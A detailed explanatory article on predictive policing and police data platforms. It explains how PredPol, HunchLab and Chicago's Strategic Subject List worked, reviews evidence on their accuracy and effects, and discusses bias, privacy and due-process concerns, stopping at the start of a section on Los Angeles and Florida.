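# Predictive policing and police data integration: how they work, whether they reduce crime, and what they do to civil liberties

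## What is predictive policing, and what data does it use?

Predictive policing uses statistical analysis of past data to choose places or people for police attention before anyone knows of a specific crime. It takes two main forms. A place-based forecast ranks small areas by the crime expected there in a coming shift, day or week. A person-based score is a number or rank that estimates how likely someone is to commit a crime or be the victim of one. Police increasingly use both alongside data-integration platforms, which link records from separate databases so that officers can search and analyse them together.

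PredPol, once the most widely used forecasting product in the United States, divided a city map into boxes roughly 500 feet across and picked out those with the highest predicted risk of property crime for patrols to visit. The Chicago police department's Strategic Subject List scored residents from 0 to 500 on their likelihood of being a "party to violence", as either the shooter or the person shot. Both examples appear in a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, a US think tank. The American company Palantir supplies Bedfordshire Police in England with a platform called Nectar. According to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK*, Nectar brings the force's existing records into a single view, and one of its applications uses data copied from phones to map the places a person has visited.

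Police often use data platforms to investigate past crimes rather than to predict new ones. Whether this counts as predictive policing depends partly on the definition. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, included it in its 2013 guide to the field, which listed identifying the perpetrators of past crimes alongside forecasting crimes, offenders and victims. The R Street Institute calls it an investigative aid and gives the example of Patternizr, a New York Police Department tool that helps analysts link burglaries, robberies and thefts across precincts. In practice, police can easily move from investigation to prediction, because records they have joined for one investigation can also be used to calculate risk scores. Privacy International, a campaign group, told Computer Weekly that it expected British plans to pool police data to create this possibility.

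### From pin maps to data platforms

Place-based prediction relies on the long-standing observation that crime clusters in certain places. Environmental criminology, which studies how surroundings shape offending, attributes these clusters to some places offering more opportunities for crime than others. A hot spot is a small area that accounts for a large share of recorded crime. Long before police used algorithms, sergeants sent extra officers to areas they thought were prone to crime. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University, called this a rudimentary form of predictive policing at a 2024 workshop, according to the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). Crime mapping replaced sergeants' hunches with maps of past offences, and hot-spot patrols put officers where those offences were most concentrated.

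The makers of forecasting software offered to predict where the next offences would happen. William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department, began working on the idea with federal officials in the late 2000s. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, funded seven police agencies to develop models, and in 2011 it backed working versions in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana. PredPol came from a collaboration between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010, and used a model that seismologists apply to earthquake aftershocks. Other early tools considered seasons, holidays and sporting events, or mapped street features such as petrol stations that stay open late.

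At the same workshop, Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, recalled that predictive policing was sold as an objective method that would help departments manage their officers and answer complaints about racial justice. Police first applied it to burglary and theft, then to gun crime, robbery and assault. Ferguson knew of no such tool for fraud, white-collar crime or crime within families, so a city's "crime forecast" has covered only some of its crime.

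Several of the best-known systems have been discontinued. Los Angeles shut down LASER, its person-focused programme, in 2019 and dropped PredPol in 2020. Chicago retired its list in 2019. Santa Cruz, the Californian city where PredPol began, banned predictive policing in 2020. Official inspectors had found that Chicago's scores were unreliable and that Los Angeles had too little data to show that PredPol reduced crime. PredPol had renamed itself Geolitica, and SoundThinking, a company known for gunshot detection, later took over its clients and made forecasting part of a wider set of products.

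The term "predictive policing" lost popularity along with the products. In the workshop's closing session, recorded in the National Academies' *Moving Forward* (2025), Ferguson observed that the term had fallen out of favour while "data-driven policing" remained popular. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief, thought that vendors were renaming and repositioning the tools, and that some of the tools could soon become standard.

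Investors and police are also putting money into systems that combine police data. Peregrine Technologies, which a former Palantir manager co-founded in 2018, sells a data platform to American city police. Firstenberg (2026) reports in *A company linked to Palantir sells controversial data analysis software* that the company raised $250 million in mid-2026 at a valuation of $6.8 billion. British police chiefs are building a national service to share local intelligence and phone evidence, with data from more than 50 law enforcement agencies. A tender put its cost at £75 million to £250 million over five years. The official in charge says the aim is to bring data together when necessary, not to create a single national platform or collect more data.

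Police use artificial intelligence mostly to help them handle this material. According to *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026), American departments use it to draft reports, analyse evidence and manage footage and case files. Prediction in the strict sense also continues. A September 2026 post in Techdirt's *predictive policing* archive describes an investigation by the news site 404 Media into US Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass what they find to local police, who then pull over drivers who are not suspected of a specific crime.

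### Where the data come from

Police data have no single origin, and how a record came to exist largely determines what an analyst can infer from it.

| Record | How it comes to exist |
|---|---|
| Crime report | A victim, witness or business tells the police about an offence, and the police classify and record it. |
| Call for service | Someone rings for help. A call handler logs the time, place and type of problem, whether or not it turns out to be a crime. |
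| Arrest record | An officer takes a person into custody. The record exists even if no conviction follows. |
| Stop or search record | An officer stops a driver or pedestrian and notes the place, the reason and the result. |
| Intelligence note | An officer writes down a tip, an informant's account or an observation, often with no proof behind it. |
| Number-plate scan | A camera photographs every passing vehicle, and software stores the plate, time and place. |
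| Phone data | Police copy the contents of a phone or its cloud account, or request records from the mobile network. |
| Bought commercial data | A company collects information for its own purposes, and a data broker sells it on. |

Police datasets include different kinds of people because they are collected in different ways. Residents decide whether to call the police, officers decide whom to stop, and plate cameras record every passing car. Ferguson noted that a forecast built on calls will differ from one built on arrests, because some people are more likely than others to call the police, some offences are more likely to prompt a call, and arrests depend on what officers do. The earthquake-inspired tool he described used calls and incident reports but not arrests. Data-integration platforms usually have no such restriction, because they are sold on their ability to take in all the data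 a force holds.

### Recorded crime is not crime

An offence enters the crime figures only if someone notices it, the police learn of it, and they record it as a crime. Some offences drop out at each step. In the United States, victims or others told the police about only 30% of property crimes in 2024, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, which draws on a national survey of victims. The share was 75% for motor vehicle theft, 41% for burglary and trespassing, and 25% for other theft. A map of other theft based on police records would leave out about three quarters of those thefts, and the missing ones may have happened in different streets from the rest.

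Victim surveys are the usual check on police figures, but they are imperfect. The National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) estimated 13.1 million property crimes in 2024. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives 18.4 million for the same year, based on a redesigned version of the survey. The higher figure includes 1.4 million acts of vandalism, but that explains only part of the gap.

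Forecasters most need to know who brought an offence to light. Police learn of reported crime from victims or witnesses, while discovered crime is recorded because officers were present to see it or searched for it. Burglary is a typical reported crime, since a householder who finds a broken window will call the police, if only because the insurer will want a crime reference number. Drug possession is usually discovered, because the buyer has no complaint to make and the offence enters the records when an officer searches someone.

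Police in England and Wales closed 72.4% of residential burglaries without identifying a suspect in the year to March 2026, compared with 10.3% of drug offences, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026). Police investigating a burglary start with a victim and have to look for the culprit, whereas in drug possession cases they have often caught the culprit before they record a crime.

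During the first coronavirus lockdown in England and Wales, in spring 2020, theft and robbery fell steeply. Recorded drug offences rose by 22% in April and 44% in May compared with the same months of 2019, mostly through possession cases, according to Police Professional's *Proactive policing sees drug-related crimes rise during coronavirus lockdown* (2020). The Office for National Statistics attributed the rise to proactive policing, saying that officers pursued drug offences while other crime was down.

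The ONS's *User guide to crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026) states that figures for drug offences "reflect levels of police activity, rather than levels of crime". The main victim survey cannot correct these figures because it leaves possession out of its count of crime, although it includes separate questions about drug use.

The two categories are not clearly separated. The Office for Statistics Regulation describes burglary in England and Wales as mostly well reported, which seems inconsistent with the American figure of 41%, though the American category also includes trespassing. Public order offences have no individual victim in the official classification, yet police closed about a third of them without identifying a suspect. Members of the public presumably reported many of these offences, since officers who witnessed them would usually have been able to identify a suspect.

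Even so, the distinction between crimes that victims report and crimes that police discover is a useful first test of any forecast. A forecast trained on burglary reports will reflect where victims live and how willing they are to call the police. One trained on drug arrests will largely reflect where officers have searched before, and new arrests in those places may then seem to confirm it, creating a feedback loop. Ferguson would exclude police-discovered crimes, public disorder and "quality-of-life" offences from the inputs. That is workable for a burglary map but much harder for a platform built to search arrests, stops and intelligence notes together.

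### The case for the tools, and four concerns

Supporters start from the fact that crime clusters. Ratcliffe told the workshop that more than half of Philadelphia's shooting victims were shot within two blocks of home, and that over 90% were non-white. He saw a chance to protect communities that the police had historically served badly. No department has enough officers to watch every block, and posting one to each district regardless of its crime rate achieves little. Ratcliffe also objected to judging the software against an ideal. "The comparison point is not no policing," he said. He sees the alternative as a sergeant's guess, which has its own biases and which outsiders cannot inspect.

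The argument for data-integration platforms rests on the volume of data police hold. London's Metropolitan Police has 2,200 datasets in more than 600 systems, and its commissioner, Mark Rowley, wants officers to be able to connect them and find patterns quickly. A single seized phone can add photographs, conversations and internet logs. Software that might link one break-in to another is appealing because nearly three-quarters of residential burglaries end without a suspect.

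Palantir tells its critics that its software acquires no new data and only organises what the customer can already access. This fairly answers the charge that the company itself collects information on the public. It does not address the concern about how much information police gather on people whom nobody suspects, through plate cameras, phone records and purchases from data brokers. British campaigners worry in particular about bulk analysis of such data combined with facial recognition.

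Privacy depends on what police do with information after they collect it. A witness may hand over a phone to help with one case and leave data behind that officers can search in another. Privacy International says many forces hold phone data from victims and witnesses as well as suspects. In 2025, one of the databases feeding Nectar held more than 1,000 records on people who had not been charged with a crime. Police legitimately need records on people they never charge, but Bedfordshire Police concedes in its own memos that there is a "medium risk" that Nectar will process personal data for purposes that are neither proportionate nor necessary.

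The worry about bias comes from how discovered crime enters police records. Where police have searched one group more than another, their records will make that group look more criminal, and software that learns from those records can repeat the pattern. The director of Statewatch, a civil liberties charity, expects this to cause over-policing of racialised groups, migrants and people in poor neighbourhoods. The harm depends heavily on what police do with a prediction. Renée Cummings, another workshop speaker, contrasted a forecast that leads to better street lighting with one that leads to harassment or an unconstitutional search.

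Due process concerns whether people can find out that a system has flagged them, see why, and get mistakes corrected. Chicago declined to disclose the variables behind its scores. Andrea Headley, who also spoke at the workshop, said there was no legal mechanism for correcting the errors of predictive systems or challenging their findings.

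## How do place-based forecasts work, and how accurate are they?

PredPol's founders, unlike the Chicago police, published the mathematics of their forecasts. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, by Mohler, Short and colleagues, describes the version they tested with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, between 2011 and 2013. Of the paper's seven authors, two co-founded PredPol, three sat on its board of advisers, and the other two worked for the police forces that took part.

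### The aftershock model

After a burglary or car crime, the place where it happened faces a higher risk of another for the next few days or weeks. Criminologists call this near-repeat victimisation. Earthquakes follow a similar pattern, with further quakes more likely nearby for a time. PredPol borrowed an earthquake model, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence, to estimate the risk of crime.

The software divides a police division into boxes of 150 by 150 metres, about the size of a city block in Foothill, one of the Los Angeles divisions in the trial. Every hour it receives the type, date, time and address of new crime reports and maps the addresses. At 4 a.m. each day it recalculates the risk in every box from the past 365 days of reports, ranks the boxes for each 12-hour shift, and puts the top 20 on a map. Commanders print the map and hand it out at roll call. In Los Angeles, officers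 were told to "get in the box" whenever they had spare time, and to decide for themselves what to do there.

For each box, the model calculates the number of crimes to expect per day at a given moment:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λ(t) is the expected rate of crime in the box at time t.
- μ is the background rate, the box's usual level of crime when nothing has happened there lately.
- tᵢ is the time of an earlier crime in the same box, and Σ means adding up the effects of all such crimes.
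- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off directly.
- ω is the speed at which the effect fades. Its inverse, 1/ω, is the average delay in days between a crime and an aftershock.
- exp is the exponential function, which here makes each boost shrink by the same proportion every day.

The formula starts with the box's usual level of crime and adds a boost for each recorded crime. The boost is largest just after the crime. Only crimes inside the box count, so a burglary across the street has no effect if the boundary runs down the middle of the street.

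The authors chose the box size and the 365 days, and the software estimates everything else from the crime reports. It starts with rough guesses for μ, θ and ω and uses them to calculate how likely each crime is to be an aftershock of an earlier one rather than part of the background. It then uses these probabilities to improve the guesses. For instance, if most of the apparent aftershocks come within a few days, ω goes up. The software repeats the cycle until the values settle.

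Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or about seven a year. Let θ be 0.2, so five crimes set off one more on average, and let ω be 0.1, so the average delay is ten days. Thefts occurred in the box one day ago and five days ago. Yesterday's crime adds 0.2 × 0.1 × exp(−0.1), or about 0.018. The older crime adds 0.2 × 0.1 × exp(−0.5), or about 0.012. With the background of 0.02, the rate is about 0.05 crimes a day.

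The box is now 2.5 times as risky as usual, but the chance of no crime there in the next day is still exp(−0.05), or about 95%. For a 12-hour shift, it is over 97%. If the rate held steady, an officer watching the box around the clock would wait an average of 20 days for a crime.

Recent crimes also matter less to the ranking than the comparison with earthquakes suggests. A box with a background rate of 0.06 and no recent crime would outrank the one in the example. In the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, 97% of the model's boxes reappeared the next day and 62% were still there after 30 days. The analyst who drew competing maps for the trial repeated only 27% of boxes the next day and 3% after 30 days. Much of the software's daily map therefore showed places with a long-standing crime problem.

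### HunchLab and its extra variables

HunchLab, a rival product from the Philadelphia company Azavea, uses far more than the times and places of crimes. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) lists its inputs for a trial that began in 2015. They included crime counts over periods from three days to a year, the time of day and year, zoning, and distances to schools, hospitals and roads. They also included household income, rents, housing vacancy rates, population density and residents' ages.

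The method relies on decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Upturn, a US non-profit, gives the example of Lincoln, Nebraska. Dividing the city into cells 500 feet across gives about 12,000 cells, and three years contain about 26,000 hours, so the software has 312 million combinations of place and hour to learn from. It takes a sample of these and builds a tree that separates the cases with a crime from those without, using questions such as whether the cell had any crime in the past year. It then builds another tree to predict the previous tree's errors, and repeats this hundreds of times.

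With too many trees, the model would match the old data perfectly but forecast badly, because it would have fit chance patterns in that data. Azavea therefore checked each version against records it had held back, and stopped adding trees when the forecasts no longer improved. A final adjustment turns probabilities into expected numbers of crimes and corrects consistent errors, such as predicting slightly too many crimes on Thursdays. Azavea also compared its models with six simple methods that an analyst might use, scoring them all on the most recent 28 days of data.

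Azavea and the police department then agreed on weights for how important it was to prevent each type of crime and how much a patrol car could help prevent it. These weights are policy choices, so two departments with identical crime could receive different maps if one gave more weight to robbery and the other to car theft.

Azavea told Upturn that it used so much other data because variables drawn only from crime records become skewed once police act on the predictions. Azavea's *Why We Sold HunchLab* adds that independent sources can reduce the bias in crime reports. It says the company excluded arrests, gang status, criminal histories and social media, and based its forecasts on crimes the public reported.

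This argument is only partly convincing. Police patrols don't change rents or bus stops, so including them does make the inputs steadier. But the software is still trained to predict recorded crime. If residents of some districts report crime more readily than residents of others, income and rent may help the model reproduce that difference. They can also raise the score of a block with few crimes because it resembles poor blocks with many. HunchLab's list of inputs did not include race, but in a segregated city, income and rents partly indicate it.

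No one can establish how much any of this mattered in Philadelphia. Azavea had pledged to log the inputs and outputs of every model, but it sold HunchLab to ShotSpotter in 2018. When Ratcliffe and his co-authors wrote up the trial, the files showing which variables influenced the forecasts were no longer available.

Land-use data have a clearer benefit when someone other than the police can act on them. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), an investigation by the US news site The Markup, describes an example from Newark, New Jersey. Analysts in Newark used risk terrain modelling, which matches crimes with features of the surroundings, and found that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces.

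### Testing forecasts that officers never saw

If officers patrol a box and no crime occurs, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have deterred an offender. Mohler and colleagues therefore ran "silent" tests, scoring forecasts that officers had not received. In Kent, they did this on 58 days in early 2013 in the Maidstone and Sevenoaks divisions. In Southwest Los Angeles, they randomly chose each day whether officers would get the model's boxes or the analyst's, and scored the set that officers did not get. This gave them 117 days for each.

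The model and the analyst each placed 20 boxes per shift. The Los Angeles analyst spent up to two hours a day choosing boxes and mostly followed clusters of recent crimes. The Kent analyst spent three or four hours a day and concentrated on places where prolific offenders lived, worked or met associates. The table gives the capture rate, which is the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes. It also includes results for a simple map of the boxes with the most crime in the previous seven days.

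| Area | Aftershock model | Analyst | Seven-day map | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The model captured 1.4 times as much crime as the analyst in Maidstone, 1.7 times as much in Sevenoaks and 2.2 times as much in Southwest, and it did not require several hours of skilled work a day. However, it still missed at least nine in ten crimes.

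The claim that software beats analysts rests here on two people, one who covered both Kent divisions and one who covered Southwest. Neither analyst did clearly better than the seven-day map. The statistical test was also one-sided, so it considered only whether the model was better. On the more usual two-sided test, the Los Angeles result remains strong, but neither Kent result reaches the conventional 5% threshold.

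A more serious gap is that the trial did not compare the model with a plain count of each box's crimes over the whole year. Such a count might have done nearly as well, since the model's boxes changed so little from day to day. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier work on homicide in which a model of this kind outperformed maps of chronic hot spots, but that result might not hold for burglary and car theft.

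### Why the accuracy figures differ so much

A forecaster can raise the capture rate by marking more of the map, so researchers often use the prediction accuracy index, which divides the share of crime captured by the share of land covered. In Maidstone, the model's boxes held 9.8% of crimes on 0.11% of the land, for an index of about 85. In Southwest, the index was 3.5. Most of that gap arises because Maidstone covers 393 square kilometres and Southwest only 34, so 20 boxes take up a far smaller share of Maidstone. The Kent analyst scored about 60 in Maidstone, far above the model's score in Los Angeles, although the model was the better forecaster in both places. The index is therefore useful for comparing methods within one area, but comparing scores from different areas is misleading.

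Another measure, the prediction efficiency index, divides the number of crimes captured by the most that the same number of cells could have captured. Ratcliffe and colleagues calculated it for property crime in five Philadelphia districts where officers could not see HunchLab's forecasts. The district averages ran from 0.18 to 0.33, so the forecasts captured about a fifth to a third of the crimes that the best choice of cells would have captured.

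Those averages leave out days without crime. Districts had no property crime in about 40% of the eight-hour shifts and no violent crime in about 70%, but HunchLab still had to select three cells per district. The researchers had also agreed to vary the selections slightly at random, because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same places was boring. Both rules made the forecasts less accurate.

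Cells this small are awkward to patrol as well as to predict. A 500-foot cell is little more than one Philadelphia block, and one-way streets forced officers to drive through the surrounding blocks to return to it. Ratcliffe and colleagues therefore added the neighbouring cells for most of their analysis. The enlarged areas covered about 7% of a district and contained about 14% of its property crime, roughly twice the share expected by chance.

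The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) is much more critical of PredPol's commercial forecasts. Reporters examined the forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, from late February to mid-December 2018. The police had paid $20,500 for the first year but told the reporters that they never used the software to direct patrols, so the city came close to a test of forecasts that police did not act on. The software issued 23,760 predictions, about 80 a day. The reporters excluded 129 predictions for boxes that officers had visited anyway, leaving 23,631.

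They counted a prediction as correct if the police received a report of the right type of crime, in that box, during that shift. They enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for errors in the addresses. Fewer than 100 predictions, or under 0.5%, were correct. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, and 0.1% for burglary.

PredPol, by then called Geolitica, did not respond to the findings. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, said only that it had not bought the code for predicting crime. Police officers in Elgin, Illinois, thought they could make similar predictions from experience. In an earlier exchange with the Elgin police, Geolitica had warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

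The Plainfield hit rate is the share of predictions that came true, while the capture rates from Los Angeles and Kent are the share of crimes that fell inside a predicted box. A forecast can do well on one measure and very poorly on the other, because there are far more boxes than crimes.

Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the types the software predicted. If each crime could match only one prediction, perfect software making 23,631 predictions would have had a hit rate of 1.4%. Even if including unreported crimes had doubled the number of known crimes and the number of matches, the actual software's hit rate would still have been below 1%.

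The Plainfield software's predictions matched 34 of the 336 crimes, a capture rate of 10%. This rate is calculated the same way as in the silent tests and is closer to their results. The silent tests can also be measured by the share of predicted boxes that had a crime. In Southwest, the model placed about 4,680 boxes over the 117 days and captured 46 crimes, so about 1% of the boxes had one. In Kent, the share was between about 1.7% and 2.6%.

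However, the results are not equivalent. In Plainfield, a prediction counted only if it had the right type of crime, which is a stricter test. But 80 boxes a day cover much of a small city, which makes it easier to capture 10% of its crime. The Markup judged the software only slightly better than throwing darts at a map and treated the 10% figure as mostly of academic interest. That undervalues the figure, because it is the only Plainfield result that can be compared with the published trial.

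Which measure matters depends on how the police use the forecast. If a sergeant is deciding where to send one spare car, a method that captures twice as much crime as the alternative is useful even if most shifts pass without a crime there. But an officer who arrives expecting to find an offender will nearly always be wrong. David Weisburd, a criminologist who had reviewed an early paper by PredPol's founders, told The Markup that sending police to places where crime does not occur can itself do harm.

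Individual successes are also poor evidence when hit rates are low. Geolitica's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who described a robbery ten feet from a predicted location. A Plainfield captain said he was not familiar with the incident. Even if it happened as described, an occasional match is likely in a city with 80 prediction boxes a day.

### What police use now, and what they plan

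In 2023 SoundThinking began moving Geolitica's customers to ResourceRouter, a product for managing patrols. SoundThinking already owned HunchLab and did not take Geolitica's prediction code, so the Plainfield figures don't measure how well its current product works. Geolitica had been moving away from forecasts. It offered police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and they chose the cheapest, which did not include automated predictions.

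In April 2026 the UK government announced that the Home Office had given police forces technology that maps knife crime in more detail, picking out hot spots as small as 0.1 square kilometres, a little over four times the area of a PredPol box. As described, the technology maps hot spots but does not forecast crime. The government also put more than £26 million into extra police activity in the 27 force areas that account for 90% of knife crime in England and Wales. According to Police Professional's *Forces to be given mapping technology to tackle knife crime hotspots*, a force must agree its target areas with the Home Office and write a plan to cut knife crime there by at least 33% over two years.

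A more ambitious national map is due by 2030. *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*, a UK government press release from August 2025, promised a real-time map of England and Wales that would "detect, track and predict" knife crime and give early warning of anti-social behaviour. The government set aside an initial £4 million, with prototypes due by April 2026. In April 2026, Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026) announced the next phase, which will extend to violence against women and girls, theft and retail crime. Pilot projects will aim to reduce crime in their target areas by 30%, beginning with knife crime. Like the 33% goal, this is a target for crime levels, so a pilot could meet it through good local work even if the forecasts were poor.

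Besides crime reports, the national map would draw on records from police, councils and social services, including the "behavioural patterns of known offenders", according to the press release. UK Research and Innovation, the public body funding the work, also wants to link health, education and online data, according to its *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?*. At least one of its four initial projects analyses networks of offenders. Unlike PredPol and HunchLab, the British plan does not keep personal histories out of its forecasts of places.

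Street-level predictions of knife crime would also have the problem seen in Plainfield. The Home Office's *Protecting lives, building hope* (2026) counts 50,430 knife-enabled offences in the year to September 2025, or about 138 a day across England and Wales. Nearly half occurred in three police force areas, so it makes sense to concentrate on certain districts. Predicting the street and shift in which an offence will occur is much harder, and most such predictions would be wrong even if the map ranked the streets well.

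The government has been gathering evidence on which variables might help with forecasting. The Home Office's *The predictors of police demand* (2026), published in July, reviewed 62 British papers containing 1,114 analyses. It linked 49 predictors to 27 kinds of crime and other incidents. Burglary, robbery and theft tended to rise with deprivation and income inequality, and violent crime with unemployment. Changes in population were also associated with changes in crime.

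These findings give some support to HunchLab's use of social data, but they do not show that adding such data makes a forecast for the next shift more accurate. The review covers statistical associations and, by its own account, cannot establish causes. It also rated the evidence for a predictor as "good" if there were seven or more analyses, whether or not their results agreed. Deprivation changes slowly, so it may help explain why one district has more burglary than another over several years but add little to a forecast of which streets burglars will target tonight.

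## How are individuals scored, and what happens to people who are flagged?

Person-based scoring applies much the same method to people that HunchLab applied to grid cells. An analyst searches old records for details that tended to come before a particular outcome, then uses those details to rank everyone on file.

The analyst first chooses what to predict and over what period, for example a gunshot injury within the next 18 months. The inputs are usually age, past arrests and past injuries, and each has a weight, the amount it adds to the score. Some departments set the weights by judgement, such as five points for gang membership, while others let software estimate them from past cases. Finally, the department picks a threshold, the score or place in the ranking above which officers will act. No formula can settle the threshold, because it depends on how many people the department can deal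 with and how much harm it does by acting on the wrong ones.

### Predicting arrests, offences or injuries

Police may want to predict who will commit a crime, but their records show only whom they arrested. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, note that Chicago police in the early 2010s made an arrest in under half of homicides and fewer than 10% of non-fatal shootings. A model trained on shooting arrests would learn only from that minority of cases, including any wrongful arrests. If detectives were quicker to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, the model would overestimate that group's risk, yet its predictions would look accurate when tested against later arrests. Nobody could measure the error because there is no complete record of who committed the shootings.

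Injuries are easier to count because most people with gunshot wounds seek medical care, and Illinois requires healthcare providers to report those wounds to the police. A model that predicts injuries can therefore be checked against nearly complete records. But it identifies people who may need protection, which is different from identifying people who may be dangerous. Later versions of Chicago's Strategic Subject List combined the two in a single outcome, "party to violence", so officers could not tell from a high score which kind of risk it meant.

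### Why a good list is mostly wrong

Suppose 500 of a city's 100,000 people will be involved in a shooting next year. The police list the 1,000 people with the highest scores, and 100 of the 500 are on it.

| | Involved in a shooting | Not involved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Not on the list | 400 | 98,600 | 99,000 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The base rate, or the share of the whole population involved, is 0.5%, so 1,000 names drawn at random would include about five of the people involved. The list's hit rate is 10%, which is 20 times better than chance, but the list still wrongly flags 900 people and misses 400 of the 500 people involved.

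Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here. The list classifies 98,700 of the 100,000 people correctly, or 98.7%, but a system that flagged nobody would score 99.5%. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the next 4,000 names included 150 more of the people involved, a list of 5,000 would find half of everyone involved, but its hit rate would drop to 5% and it would wrongly flag 4,750 people.

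If the score meant a one-in-ten chance of being involved in a shooting, it implied that nine in ten people would avoid one, so in that sense the 900 are not mistakes. Officers make a mistake when they treat that chance as a finding about the person. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, argue that the harm from false positives therefore depends on what police do next. An unnecessary offer of cheap, harmless help does little damage, whereas an intrusive or damaging response makes the same error rate "a huge problem".

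### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the list for the Chicago police, who received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work. The version that police piloted in 2013 predicted only who would be murdered, and it used just two inputs. The first was the number of people arrested with the subject who later became homicide victims. The second was the number of homicide victims who had been arrested with one of the subject's co-arrestees. The model covered five years of co-arrests and gave recent ones more weight.

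The estimated risk rose faster with each extra link because the researchers had fitted a quadratic curve. In early tests, people with many links had estimated odds of being murdered that were thousands of times those of the general public. Saunders and her co-authors, who evaluated the pilot for RAND, thought such figures probably reflected the shape of the curve more than real danger. The designers capped the multiplier at "500+".

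Each of the 22 police districts was supposed to receive the names of its 20 highest-scoring people, plus anyone else who scored 500 or more. But headquarters staff reviewed the names and used their own intelligence to decide who went on the list. In March 2013 they settled on 426 people, some of whom had lower scores than people they left off.

District commanders received the names with almost no instructions. The evaluators interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district and watched 48 presentations at the department's performance meetings. More than two-thirds of the presentations did not mention the list. Most districts told officers to contact the people on it, either at home or when officers happened to see them. In one district, the commander or her representative made the visits with a non-profit that coordinates services for former offenders, but the evaluators could not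 tell whether anyone received help.

Saunders and colleagues studied whether being listed changed what happened to people over the following year. Because Chicago would not choose names at random, they compared listed people with unlisted people who had similar scores, ages and arrest histories. Listed people were 39% more likely to have a recorded interaction with the police, but no less likely to be murdered or wounded.

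After the list appeared, the city had about four fewer homicides a month. But the researchers found a similar drop when they repeated the analysis with several earlier start dates, so the decline had started before the list.

Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list, so a perfect intervention for all 426 people listed would have prevented under 1% of the killings. The three victims made up 0.7% of the list, a homicide rate 233 times that of Chicagoans with no criminal record and nearly 50 times that of the city as a whole. The list identified people at much higher risk, but it was of very little use for reducing the murder rate.

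Listed people were 2.88 times more likely than the matched group to be arrested for a shooting. This was the only significant result among five outcomes, and it rests on nine arrested people on the list and five in the matched group, so chance may have played a part. The difference may also reflect how names were chosen. Headquarters staff relied partly on intelligence that the researchers could not see, and they may have picked people who were already more involved in shootings.

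Chicago police offered the simpler explanation that detectives searched the list for suspects after a shooting. The evaluators found this more convincing than the idea that the list had provoked violence, but they could not rule out that idea because four of the nine arrests had no recorded shooting date. They suggested that the list might have helped solve crimes. If so, police had used a list of likely murder victims to find suspects.

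### From 426 names to nearly 400,000

After the pilot, the list grew to 399,412 scored people by July 2018, equal to about 15% of Chicago's population. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that everyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, even if they had no history of violence. An arrest for a minor driving offence was enough, but gunshot victims with no arrests were not scored.

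Version 5 used eight inputs:

- times the person had been a shooting victim
- times the person had been a victim of aggravated battery or assault
- age at latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher
- arrests for violent incidents
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- arrests for drugs
- gang affiliation
- whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling.

Version 6 replaced scores with risk tiers in January 2019 and stopped using drug arrests and gang affiliation. Police had labelled nearly 65,000 people as gang members, and a press analysis copied in the AI Incident Database suggests that a label applied so widely had little predictive value.

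The designers reported that later versions did much better than the pilot, with 29% of the top 400 people involved in gun violence within 18 months. But neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5. When RAND published its study of the first version, the department replied that it was already using the fifth.

One programme used the scores to refer people to social services, and another used them to help police and prosecutors single out repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. From March 2015, officers also wrote scores into arrest reports. Everyone in the department could see them, and they reached the county sheriff, prosecutors and sometimes the mayor's office, although senior police staff had told the inspectors that no outside agency had access to them.

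The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the scores were unreliable. The department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019, so they did not reflect anything people did or stopped doing in that time. Some files were missing ages, and others recorded criminal activity after the person's death. Training was also poor. One district commander guessed that 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department's data showed that 16.3% were confirmed members.

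Arrests counted towards a score even if prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted the person. Someone who received an official warning visit because of their score might face harsher charges if police arrested them again. Chicago ended the scoring on 1 November 2019, but police continued the warning visits, using other means to identify people.

### Points in Los Angeles, home visits in Florida

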